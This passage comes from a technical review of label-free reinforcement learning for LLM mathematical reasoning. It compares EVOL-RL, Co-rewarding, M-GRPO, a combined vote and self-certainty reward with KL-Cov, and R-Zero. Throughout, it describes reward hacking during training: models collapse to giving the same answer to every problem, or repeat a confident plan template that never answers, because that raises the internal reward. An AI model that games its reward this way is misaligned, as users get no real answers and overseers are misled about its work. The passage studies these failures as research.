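Correct minority answers also survived better under EVOL-RL. Among problems with a wrong majority answer, the share with at least one correct minority solution fell from 46.6% to 34.4% over 180 steps of TTRL, but stayed nearly flat under EVOL-RL, going from 50.1% to 50.9%. The novelty reward cannot be the direct cause. A lone minority solution receives at most −0.5 and a majority solution at least 0.5, so by the sign test above, the minority answer still becomes less likely. The entropy term may have preserved correct minority answers,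 or more varied reasoning may have produced them in other ways. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong majority may still never be overturned.

Giving novelty more weight soon reduced accuracy. At three times the default weight, the most novel minority solution could receive as much reward as the least novel majority one, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. At four times the default, accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.4%, compared with 67.4% for the untrained model.

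Much of EVOL-RL's benefit may not be specific to training without correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues added its three components to training with correct answers on the MATH training set, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on AIME 2025. When trained on the same set without answers, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by 8.6 and 10.7 points on those tests. The components seem to improve GRPO in general, and ground-truth training would keep most of the advantage.

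The runs were also too short to test whether EVOL-RL prevents a late loss of accuracy. At 8 problems per step, 180 steps cover 1,440 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' plain majority-vote run on DAPO peaked only after at least 6,400 problems. A check of EVOL-RL on a 35-billion-parameter model lasted only 30 steps.

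## Labels from a slowly updated copy of the model: Co-rewarding and M-GRPO

In plain majority voting, the model being trained also produces the votes that determine its reward, so each update influences the next vote. An exploration bonus weakens this feedback loop by keeping other answers among the rollouts. Co-rewarding and M-GRPO instead take some or all of the votes from a slowly updated copy of the model, so a sudden shift in the model cannot immediately shift its labels.

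### A teacher that trails the student

Researchers call the slow copy the teacher and the model in training the student. After each step, every parameter of the teacher moves a little toward the student's:

new teacher = m × old teacher + (1 − m) × student,

where the weight m is just below 1. The result is an exponential moving average of all the student's past versions. After t steps, the original model's share of that average is m^t. With m = 0.99, the share falls to one half after log 0.5 / log 0.99 steps, or about 69.

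| Weight m | Steps until half the teacher comes from newer versions | Original model's share after 300 steps | Eventual lag behind a steadily changing student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 17 | under 0.001% | 24 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 | 5% | 99 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 | 74% | 999 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 97% | 9,999 steps |

The lag in the last column, m/(1 − m), does not grow with the length of the run. With m = 0.99, a flaw in the trained model's behavior that lasts for several hundred steps will also appear in the teacher.

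### What older labels can correct

Collapse under majority voting is largely a habit that spreads across problems, such as ending every solution in 1, and the reasoning before the answer can survive it. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after it collapsed under majority voting. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 73.4% to 2.8%, but its score on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, only fell from 53.0% to 52.8%. In one of their examples, a model trained with majority voting correctly worked out 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer.

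A teacher from before the habit formed still gives varied answers, so its labels count against the student's repeated one. Ding's two-answer model can illustrate this. With half the problems at a logit of 0.5 and half at −0.5, a shared upward shift of 0.1 grew under majority voting. Suppose a frozen teacher instead labels the first half + and the second half −. Training pushes each problem's logit toward its label with strength p(1 − p), the rate at which the probability p changes with the logit. After the same shift, the upward push on the first half is 0.229 and the downward push on the second is 0.240, so the shift shrinks.

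A moving teacher protects less than a fixed one because its votes change as it absorbs the shift, and once it has caught up, they reinforce the shift again. The delay could still determine whether training collapses, because in Ding's account collapse depends on timing. If the student becomes confident on individual problems before the teacher absorbs the shift, the shift may come too late to overturn the student's answers.

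Delaying the teacher's updates helps much less when the majority answer to a single problem is wrong. The teacher and student start out identical, so if a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.30, the wrong answer leads in both models. The student trains toward that answer, and the teacher follows the student. Because the teacher changes slowly, its votes stay close for longer and the correct answer wins by chance more often, but the wrong answer is still more likely to win.

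### A slow copy with a quarter of the votes

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) begin *M-GRPO* with failures in long training runs. They trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH using either majority voting or Intuitor. In both cases, the reward rose and then fell, along with accuracy on the test problems.

Next they tried more rollouts, using majority voting on Qwen3-4B-Base. The best MATH-500 score was 75.2% with 16 rollouts, 74.1% with 32, 79.2% with 64 and 76.2% with 128. Larger groups delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, although the paper's list of contributions includes the claim that more rollouts make the failure worse. On DAPO-17k, however, He et al. found that training collapsed sooner with larger groups. The model, the problems and the KL penalty all differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Even when training is stable, more rollouts may not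 be worth the extra time. In a version of outcome-masked GRPO, *Don't Peek at the Answer* measured the same average score, 34.4%, with 8 rollouts and with 64, although each step took five times as long with 64.

M-GRPO chooses each pseudo-label by majority vote over rollouts from both the model being trained and a slowly updated copy of it. With 32 rollouts per problem, 24 come from the model being trained and 8 from the copy. GRPO then updates the model on its own 24 rollouts.

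The slow copy casts only a quarter of the votes. If the student's rollouts favor a wrong answer by 17 to 7, that answer still wins 17 to 15 even when all eight of the slow copy's votes go to the correct one. The slow copy can therefore change the label only while the student is fairly divided, so any protection has to come early in training.

A second component removes unusually confident rollouts before the vote and the update. For each problem, it finds the first and third quartiles of the rollouts' entropies and sets a cutoff at the first quartile minus 0.75 times the distance between the two. It discards any rollout with entropy below the cutoff. If the quartiles are 0.30 and 0.50, the cutoff is 0.15. The cutoff falls as the model becomes more confident. If every entropy halves, so does the cutoff, and the same rollouts survive. The filter can remove outliers, but it cannot stop a decline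 in entropy that all rollouts share. In practice, entropy did fall more gradually than under plain majority voting.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on MATH.

| Test | Untrained | Majority vote, best | Majority vote, final | Slow copy, final | Slow copy and filter, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 61.5 | 79.2 | 47.5 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
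| AIME 2025 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 14.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.4 | 38.3 | 28.5 | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.6 | 19.7 | 16.1 | 27.1 | – |

(The paper labels the slow-copy results as a second majority-vote run, but the LiveCodeBench score matches the gain that its text reports for M-GRPO.)

Majority voting ended below its starting accuracy on MATH-500, with a retention of 60%. M-GRPO's final checkpoint matched the best majority-vote checkpoint, which came from a run with twice as many rollouts. This is a practical advantage because an operator without correct answers could not have identified the best majority-vote checkpoint. The filter added little, as its two-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem.

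It is harder to judge how long the stability lasted, because the published settings don't include the number of steps. They do specify 8 problems per step, at which rate it would take 8,000 steps to cover the 64,000 problems in He and colleagues' most stable run. The paper also doesn't give the value of m used, and mentions 0.99 only as an example of a high one. If m was 0.99, the slow copy would have caught up within a few hundred steps.

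### A slow copy that sets every label

Co-rewarding relies more heavily on the teacher. In its second version, the teacher writes eight solutions to each problem, and their majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for the student's eight solutions, without counting the student's own answers. The teacher also serves as the reference model for the KL penalty, so training needs no additional network.

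The first version takes its labels from reworded questions, and the third combines the first two. Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH for 170 to 220 steps and on DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO-17k, for 300 to 330 steps. Each step used 128 problems. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training set and model | Before | Majority vote | Reworded questions | Slow teacher | Both | Ground truth |
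|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 47.0 |
| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| DAPO-14k, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2 | 42.8 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |

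The slow-teacher runs did not collapse on either training set. On DAPO-14k they covered about 38,000 to 42,000 problems, or three passes through the set. He and colleagues, using their default settings, saw majority voting fail on DAPO-17k after about 18,000 problems. The slow teacher therefore seems to help prevent collapse, although the two experiments used different models and batch sizes.

The slow teacher's lead over majority voting is smaller if majority voting is scored before it collapses. The table's 73.4% for majority voting with Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k is from before the collapse, and the slow teacher's lead there is 4.4 points. The paper highlights a GSM8K score of 94.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, above the 87.2% from ground-truth training. The untrained model scored 27.8% on these school-level problems, so much of the gain from training probably comes from better formatting. On AIME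 2024, ground-truth training did much better, scoring 24.6% against the slow teacher's 16.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also froze the teacher to see whether its updates mattered. In four comparisons, the updated teacher scored 1.6 to 4.8 points higher on MATH-500. Its pseudo-labels became more accurate during training, while a frozen teacher's stayed about 25% accurate for Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k. Shafayat and colleagues had found little advantage in updating the votes, but the updated votes in their comparison came from the student itself.

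A schedule gradually slowed the teacher's updates by raising m from about 0.99 at the start to almost 1 at the end. In a 300-step run, the first half replaces about 70% of the original model. The second half replaces only about a quarter of what the teacher then contains, so for most of that half the student learns from a nearly frozen copy. The original model still makes up a little over a fifth of the final teacher.

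The schedule stretches with the planned length of the run, so this protection would weaken in longer training. Halfway through a 3,000-step run, the teacher would still be replacing half of itself every 140 steps, and almost nothing of the original model would remain. Stability over 300 steps therefore does not show that the method would be stable over 3,000.

The teacher's labels also can only correct a student that still sometimes gives another answer, so they can't help one that has fully collapsed. If all eight of the student's rollouts end in 1 and the teacher's label is 142, all eight earn the same reward, 0, so GRPO makes no update.

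Updating the teacher slowly helps preserve variety in the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base directly on the 83 AMC problems, its average accuracy over 64 samples was 49.3% with the slow teacher, slightly below the 51.4% with majority voting. But it solved 91.6% of the problems at least once with the slow teacher, compared with 85.5% with majority voting.

### Votes from reworded questions

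Rewording the digit problem (how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 4) shows how the first version of Co-rewarding can help. An equivalent question is how many ways three children can share four identical sweets if the first child must get at least one. The answer is still 10, but the new wording makes explicit the easily forgotten condition that the first digit cannot be zero.

Suppose the student's eight solutions to the original question are again three 10s, four 15s and a 9, while its solutions to the reworded question are six 10s and two 15s. Co-rewarding labels each question with the most common answer to the other. The original is therefore labeled 10, and its three correct solutions get an advantage of +1.29. But the reworded question is labeled 15, so its two wrong solutions get an advantage of +1.73.

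The swap therefore helps because the labels conflict until the two questions produce the same majority answer, not because it selects the better label. A mistake that depends on the wording is harder to sustain than it would be if each question were labeled by its own majority vote. Mistakes that survive rewording, such as answering 1 to every question, are no harder to sustain than before.

The experiments fit this. The reworded-question version was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because rewording changed the MATH questions more. In a large language model's scoring of the differences, sentence complexity rose by 9.1% on MATH and 4.2% on DAPO-14k. But the DAPO-14k runs were also longer and used almost twice as many different problems, either of which could explain the collapse.

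Training on MATH did not stay stable either. *Don't Peek at the Answer* trained this version for ten passes, or about 590 steps, and the model drifted toward high entropy. That experiment did not include the slow teacher.

Swapping the labels contributed only part of the improvement. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on both sets of MATH questions with ordinary majority votes, it scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and 93.5% on GSM8K. Swapping raised these scores to 81.2% and 93.7%. The method also needs a capable model to write the new questions, and the main experiments used Qwen3-32B, which is much larger than the models being trained. When Qwen3-1.7B replaced it, it wrote usable versions of only 27% of the problems, and the two scores fell to 78.2% and 87.4%.

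### After the teacher catches up

There seems to be no published label-free run that clearly continued long after a slow teacher caught up with its student. The closest evidence comes from self-distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities instead of a voted answer.

In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way for 300 steps on science questions and tool use. Their teacher also received a successful solution when the student had produced one, so the method relied on correct answers. They compared updating the teacher by a moving average (m = 0.96), by a full copy of the student every 50 steps, and by a gated copy, made only if enough steps had passed, the reward had improved since the last copy and response lengths were not becoming erratic. The table gives best and final accuracy in percent.

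| Task | Moving average | Copy every 50 steps | Gated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 79.8 → 71.3 | 74.4 → 0.0 | 80.9 → 80.6 |
| Biology | 56.9 → 47.1 | 56.0 → 0.0 | 57.3 → 48.5 |
| Physics | 72.8 → 66.0 | 70.2 → 67.0 | 73.5 → 70.3 |
| Tool use | 64.1 → 48.1 | 61.2 → 46.7 | 64.3 → 53.6 |

By the end, the moving average contained almost nothing of the original model. It never collapsed, but its retention was only 75% to 91%, and in chemistry its entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the student's drift accumulating in the teacher. Copying the student every 50 steps had worked best in a 100-step chemistry test. In the longer run, the copy at step 150 was made while the student was unstable, and accuracy collapsed at step 189.

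Copying the student into the teacher only when the reward had improved enough worked best, but this check would be unreliable without correct answers. In chemistry, the teacher was updated three times, the last at step 130, and then stayed frozen because the reward, which measured correctness, never improved enough again. A majority-vote reward also rises as a model collapses, so the same check could allow a failing student to be copied into the teacher.

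Other self-distillation experiments gave conflicting results on whether to update the teacher during training. *It Takes Two* (2026) found that a moving-average teacher worked best on a privacy task. Using the current student as its own teacher caused significant degradation within a few passes, and a fixed teacher became outdated. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a moving-average teacher with m = 0.95 shortened responses more sharply and hurt accuracy more than a fixed one, apparently because a more confident student produced a more confident teacher.

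The labels can also come from a different model. In *Co-RL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supply each other's rewards. Both finished about 22 points above TTRL on MATH-500, where TTRL had collapsed late in training. Models from different families are less likely to share a mistake than two versions of one model, so each can sometimes correct the other's wrong majority answer. They still reinforce a wrong answer when both favor it.

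## Two internal rewards combined and trained for 340 steps

Slow teachers keep the labels from changing as fast as the model does. Joarder and colleagues instead make a high score harder to get and leave the labels alone. Their method, published in May 2026 and revised in November, rewards agreement and confidence together and restrains the updates that lower entropy most. No other paper claims so directly that reasoning can stay stable over long training without correct answers.

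### An answer reward and a confidence reward

The first reward is a form of majority voting over the seven rollouts for a problem, and the second is the self-certainty of the whole solution, as in Intuitor. Each counts for half. Solutions that put the final answer in a box get an extra reward, with a weight of 0.1, added to the voting reward.

Each reward discourages a trick that the other allows. The vote rewards incoherent text that ends in a shared answer, but such text tends to lower self-certainty. Repeating a confident phrase without giving an answer can raise self-certainty, but it earns no reward from the vote.

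Suppose seven rollouts for the digit problem all end in boxed answers, four with the correct answer, 10, and three with 15. The self-certainty scores below are invented. The method standardizes each reward within the group and then averages the two results. The last column shows the result of averaging the raw rewards first (with a majority-vote reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 otherwise) and then standardizing.

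| Answer | Self-certainty | Vote, standardized | Self-certainty, standardized | Advantage | Advantage if averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.0 | +0.87 | −0.83 | +0.02 | −0.62 |
| 10 | 18.5 | +0.87 | −0.55 | +0.16 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 19.0 | +0.87 | −0.28 | +0.30 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 20.5 | +0.87 | +0.55 | +0.71 | +0.83 |
| 15 | 18.0 | −1.15 | −0.83 | −0.99 | −1.20 |
| 15 | 19.0 | −1.15 | −0.28 | −0.72 | −0.62 |
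| 15 | 23.5 | −1.15 | +2.21 | +0.53 | +1.99 |

Averaging the two rewards before standardizing them leaves the vote with almost no influence, because self-certainty varies over several points and the vote over only one. Three of the four correct solutions become less probable, and the very confident mistake gets by far the largest boost. Standardizing each reward separately makes all four correct solutions more probable, but the confident mistake still gains more than three of them, so the second reward does not prevent training from reinforcing confident mistakes.

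### Why each reward has its own scale

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced separate standardization for training with several external rewards, such as correctness and format. Its simplest example has two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second rollout earns both rewards. Standardizing each reward separately doubles the advantages to −1.41 and +1.41 in that case, so earning both rewards counts for more than earning one.

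Joarder and colleagues tested whether to average the two rewards before or after standardizing them, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and leaving the rest of their method unchanged. Averaging first lowered the best GSM8K score from 73.0% to 69.4%, and the score at step 280 from 67.2% to 46.5%. It also gave self-certainty 10 to 20 times as large an effect on the model's token probabilities as the vote, while standardizing the rewards separately gave them similar effects.

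The order of operations may not be the only difference between the two versions. Joarder and colleagues say both produce advantages of the same overall size, but the average of two unrelated standardized scores has a standard deviation of only 0.71. Liu and colleagues avoid this reduction by standardizing the combined advantages again across the whole batch, and some of their runs failed to converge without that step. The formula Joarder and colleagues give does not include it. But their optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels differences in overall size, so the order of operations probably explains most of the gap.

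Liu and colleagues also warn that a model tends to optimize whichever reward is easier to raise, even when it has a lower weight. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one is satisfied. Here, that would mean rewarding self-certainty only in rollouts with the majority answer. In the example, the confident 15 would then receive neither reward.

### The 2% of tokens that lower entropy most

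The third component, KL-Cov, comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues' study of training with ground-truth rewards, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Across 11 open models, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in the same period. Accuracy R followed entropy H closely along the curve

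R = −a × e^H + b,

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy can rise no further than b − a. A model that spends its entropy early therefore stops improving early.

Entropy falls when probable tokens have high advantages and improbable ones have low advantages. KL-Cov scores each token's contribution as

(log-probability − batch average) × (advantage − batch average).

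Suppose the batch averages are −0.3 for log-probability and 0 for advantage. A token with probability 0.99 in the example's best rollout, which has an advantage of +0.71, scores 0.21. A token with probability 0.02 in the worst rollout, which has an advantage of −0.99, scores 3.58. A common token cannot score high, because its log-probability is at most 0.3 above the average. The highest scores therefore go mainly to unlikely tokens in poor rollouts, whose probabilities training would otherwise push toward zero.

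KL-Cov selects the highest-scoring tokens and penalizes any change in their probability since the model wrote the rollout. Joarder and colleagues select the top 2%, which is about 18,000 tokens per step if solutions average 1,000 tokens. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which uses KL-Cov as a baseline, lists a fraction of 0.02%, one hundredth of that.

KL-Cov helps when training uses correct answers. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), which summarizes the entropy study in a training library's documentation, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. When the baseline's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high.

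Those results don't carry over directly to internal rewards, because an answer key penalizes confident mistakes and self-certainty rewards them.

### Removing one part at a time

Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH training set and tested it every 20 steps, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. The table gives accuracy in percent. Most runs lasted 340 steps, but those in the second and fourth rows lasted 280.

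| Reward | GSM8K, best → final | MATH-500, best → final | When GSM8K accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 74.9 → 73.2 | 59.0 → 56.0 | did not |
| Voting | 75.0 → 0.0 | 55.6 → 1.4 | between steps 120 and 140 |
| Self-certainty | 72.9 → 0.0 | 51.4 → 0.0 | gradually, reaching zero by step 200 |
| Self-certainty with KL-Cov | 72.6 → below 1 | 51.2 → below 1 | after step 200 |
| Both rewards | 73.2 → 1.1 | 53.6 → 2.4 | between steps 240 and 260 |
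| Both rewards with KL-Cov | 73.0 → 64.9 | 55.0 → 50.6 | did not |

At their peaks on GSM8K, all the internal rewards came within about two points of ground-truth training, and voting alone matched it. Combining the rewards kept the model usable for longer during training but did not make it more capable. This matters most to someone who has no labeled problems to help decide when to stop.

With voting alone, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% at step 120 to zero at step 140. The decline appeared earlier on MATH-500, where accuracy had already fallen from 55.6% to 35.4% by step 120. After the collapse, solutions grew longer and entropy rose while the answers converged, much as in Shafayat and colleagues' run.

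Self-certainty alone failed slowly and in the opposite way. GSM8K accuracy fell from 64.8% at step 80 to 44.9% at step 140 and 22.4% at step 160. By step 240, the model typically introduced a step-by-step plan, wrote that step 1 was to determine some quantity, then introduced the plan again and never gave an answer. Adding KL-Cov doubled accuracy at step 160 to 46.2%, but final accuracy was still below 1%.

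With both rewards and KL-Cov, the model kept 88.9% of its best accuracy on GSM8K, 92.0% on MATH-500 and 93.3% on MMLU-Pro. The model trained with ground-truth answers kept 97.7%, 94.9% and 100%. The final GSM8K score is well above the 55.3% that Roy and colleagues measured for the untrained model, so better formatting probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

However, GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.0% at step 60 to 68.3% at step 160, 67.2% at step 280 and 64.9% at step 340, the lowest score at any checkpoint after the peak. With about 1,320 test problems, a score near 65% has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, so the eight-point fall is too large to be noise in the test. The run was still losing accuracy on this benchmark when it ended, though it did not collapse.

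### Why a second reward delays collapse

Two rewards may last longer than one because standardized scores are bounded in small groups. In a group of seven, no standardized score can exceed √6, or 2.45, and a rollout reaches that value only when the other six have equal scores. Suppose six rollouts agree and the seventh is a confident template with no answer. The template gets −2.45 from the vote and at most +2.45 from self-certainty, so its advantage cannot be positive and the trick cannot spread as long as the other rollouts agree.

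That protection weakens when the vote is split. In the example, the confident 15 belonged to a minority of three and lost only 1.15 from the vote, which its self-certainty easily outweighed. Hard problems split the vote most often, so a confident minority answer can most easily outweigh the vote on those problems.

When all seven answers in a group match, the vote contributes nothing, but self-certainty still produces an update. Standardization scales differences in self-certainty to the same size, however small they are. As the model gives unanimous answers to more problems, a growing share of its training rewards confidence alone. The vote also contributes nothing when every rollout omits an answer, so it cannot correct a model that has fully adopted the template.

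This fits how the run without KL-Cov ended. Its solutions became short and formulaic, as they do under self-certainty, not long and disordered as under voting.

Part of the advantage over Intuitor may come from the small reward for boxed answers, which the Intuitor run did not have. Intuitor's final template never produced a boxed answer, so even a weak reward for one would discourage that template. The voting-only run in the ablation also lacked the KL-Cov penalty, so we can't tell from it whether voting still needs self-certainty when that penalty is used.

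### Larger and newer models

Qwen2.5-3B was more stable under every reward. The table gives the best and final accuracy over 340 steps.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 87.0 → 85.3 | 66.0 → 65.2 | 41.5 → 40.7 |
| Self-certainty | 82.5 → 0.0 | 61.2 → 0.8 | 39.3 → 28.0 |
| Both rewards | 83.6 → 80.4 | 64.6 → 47.4 | 40.2 → 35.7 |
| Both rewards with KL-Cov | 84.2 → 80.1 | 64.0 → 62.2 | 40.0 → 39.8 |

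With the full method, the final model retained between 95.2% and 99.5% of its best accuracy on the three benchmarks, about as much as with ground-truth training. This is the best evidence for the method. KL-Cov made a large difference on MATH-500 but none on GSM8K, where accuracy finished at about 80% with or without it.

The other two models had shorter runs. Qwen2.5-7B trained for 240 steps, until a 12-hour limit ended the run, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained for 200. Joarder and colleagues list the absence of collapse in extended training among their main results. The Qwen2.5-7B run is the more demanding test, because that model fell to zero by step 100 under Intuitor. Qwen3-1.7B-Base declined only slowly under Intuitor, so 200 steps are too few to tell whether the combined method prevents collapse or fails slowly.

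### Long training, but short reasoning

The paper's claim of long-horizon stability covers only how long training lasts, not how long the solutions are. With KL-Cov, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average solution stayed between 1,000 and 1,300 tokens through step 280, close to its original length, and training capped solutions at 3,072 tokens. Preserving that length is an improvement over Intuitor, but these are not long chains of reasoning.

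AIME, the hardest test, gives almost no information. At step 160, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the full method solved one of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. With either ground-truth training or Intuitor, it solved two from 2024 and one from 2025. The smaller model solved none with any internal reward.

Final-answer accuracy can also overstate how sound the reasoning remains. In one of the paper's examples, one party venue costs $200 plus $5 per guest for food, and another costs $25 per guest with food included, so they cost the same for 10 guests. The model trained on both rewards, without KL-Cov, added the food charge to the wrong venue, solved 200 = 30x to get 20/3, and then gave 10 as its answer. The paper counts this as a correct derivation. One example doesn't show how common such solutions are, but neither voting nor final-answer accuracy would detect them.

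### One run of each kind

Joarder and colleagues trained each configuration only once because each run took several days. Their statistical tests compare two particular checkpoints on the same problems. On GSM8K at step 200, for example, the version with KL-Cov beat the version without it (p = 0.030). These tests do not show whether a second run of either version would collapse at the same point.

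Repeated runs are especially important for testing KL-Cov, because changing the penalty's strength had so little effect. On the smaller model, weights of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 all stayed stable through step 280, and GSM8K accuracy at step 160 varied by less than three points. Joarder and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. But at 0.0005, the penalty changes the training update for a token with an advantage of 0.7 by less than a tenth of a percent. Oddly, this weak penalty worked as well as one 200 times stronger. Besides adding the penalty, KL-Cov exempts the selected tokens from GRPO's clipping rule.

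Luck could explain part of the result. Of the four runs with both rewards, the three with the KL-Cov penalty lasted to step 280 and the one without it collapsed. If the penalty had no effect and one of the four runs was going to collapse, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the run without the penalty. But Intuitor also declined more slowly with KL-Cov, and the MATH-500 result on the larger model favors the penalty too, so it probably does help, though how much is unclear.

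The number of updates per batch also matters, because the KL-Cov penalty compares the current model with the version that generated the rollouts. At the first update on a new batch, the two are identical except for small numerical differences between the sampling and training software, so the penalty has almost no effect until the second update. The Qwen3 run used each batch twice, but the published settings for the two main models do not list the number of updates per batch. If it was one, KL-Cov could hardly have prevented the collapse, and if it was two or more, the runs covered fewer problems than they would have with a new batch at every step.

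### Did the updates shrink before the end?

A run can also look stable because its last updates are too small to change much. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose over the first 10% of training and then fell along a cosine curve. The paper does not state how long that curve was. If it ended at step 340, the learning rate would have been

½ × (1 + cos(π × (step − 34) / 306))

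times its maximum after the warm-up. That is 64% at step 160, 24% at step 240, 16% at step 260 and 4% at step 300. The last 80 steps together would amount to about four steps at full size, or under 3% of all the training in the run. If the researchers had instead planned the curve for 680 steps, the rate at step 340 would still have been 59% of its maximum.

Two failures suggest that shrinking updates were not the only thing keeping the full method stable. The version without KL-Cov collapsed on the smaller model between steps 240 and 260, and Intuitor first fell below half its best GSM8K score on the larger model at step 280. If all the runs followed the same schedule, updates that late were still large enough to cause such failures, so the schedule does not invalidate the comparison between methods. However, the last steps are poor evidence of what would happen if training continued at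 a normal rate.

### About 43,000 problems

Each step used 882 rollouts, which an early version of the paper mistakenly counted as 882 problems, giving 40 passes through the data. A full run used 42,840 problems, or just under six passes through the MATH training set. If each batch was used for two updates, the total is 21,420 problems, or about three passes.

The runs are easier to compare with others when measured in training problems rather than steps. The run with voting alone failed after 15,000 to 18,000 problems, close to the roughly 18,000 at which reward accuracy collapsed in He and colleagues' default majority-vote run. The run with both rewards failed after 30,000 to 33,000. The full method had not collapsed by 43,000, but He and colleagues' most stable settings lasted until about 64,000. All these figures assume that each batch was used once, and the models and training problems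 differ between the studies.

Reaching 64,000 problems would take about 508 steps, only 168 more than Joarder and colleagues ran, or about 1,016 if each batch is used for two steps. A run of that length at a constant learning rate would be a much better test than adding another benchmark at step 160.

Even a run several times longer than 340 steps might be too short to reveal a collapse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of controlling entropy in training with ground-truth rewards, including KL-Cov and the closely related Clip-Cov. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that Clip-Cov blocks updates to a few high-scoring tokens instead of penalizing them, as KL-Cov does. In the 2026 comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600. By step 4,000 it scored 0.2%, its solutions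 ran to the length limit, and it almost never boxed an answer. KL-Cov had the best average of the methods at that size, so the failure may be specific to Clip-Cov. But the Clip-Cov model collapsed even with ground-truth rewards, and only after more than ten times as many steps as Joarder and colleagues trained their models for.

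## Models that write their own problems: R-Zero and its successors

Nearly every run described so far used problems written by people. A model can also train without them if one copy writes new problems and another solves them, with majority votes as labels. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) introduced the version that the later methods in this section modify. Accuracy has usually peaked after three or four rounds, although the approach seems well suited to long training because the supply of problems is unlimited and their difficulty can rise with the model's ability.

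### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model, a challenger and a solver. Each round has three stages:

1. GRPO trains the challenger for 5 steps to write difficult mathematics problems. The solver stays fixed and answers each problem 10 times.
2. The challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the solver again answers each one 10 times. Its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A problem stays in the training set only if 3 to 7 of the 10 answers match that label.
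3. GRPO trains the solver for 15 steps on the remaining problems, using the stored labels.

If a share s of the solver's answers match the most common one, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |s − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for repetition, and never less than zero. Before the penalty, a problem earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten do. The penalty groups problems with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch, so a problem whose near-copies fill a fifth of the batch loses 0.2.

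Preferring an even split makes sense because GRPO learns nothing from a unanimous group, and rewards of 0 and 1 vary most when half of them are 1. Huang and colleagues also cite a lower bound on how far the solver is from the best possible policy. The bound is proportional to s(1 − s), so it is largest when s is one half. But s measures agreement, and the rewards vary just as much when the label is wrong. An even split should therefore produce a large update, which could move the solver toward or away from the correct answer.

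### Why half-solved problems have poor labels

Suppose every problem has one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and ties in the vote break at random. The table shows what happens to three kinds of problem when the solver answers each one 10 times.

| Solver's chance of the correct answer | Chance of passing the filter | Label correct, all problems | Label correct, problems that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
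| 90% | 7% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 60% | 82% | 73% | 69% |
| 40% | 82% | 27% | 31% |

If the challenger writes equal numbers of each kind, 67% of the labels are correct before filtering and 52% afterward, because the filter discards most of the easy problems, which had the reliable labels. Shafayat and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the third of DAPO with the highest agreement. Their training run stayed stable, but the model soon had little left to learn.

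### Early gains, then decline

Huang and colleagues tested the solver after every round on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The 8-billion-parameter results come from the *R-Zero* project page.

| Qwen3 base model | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
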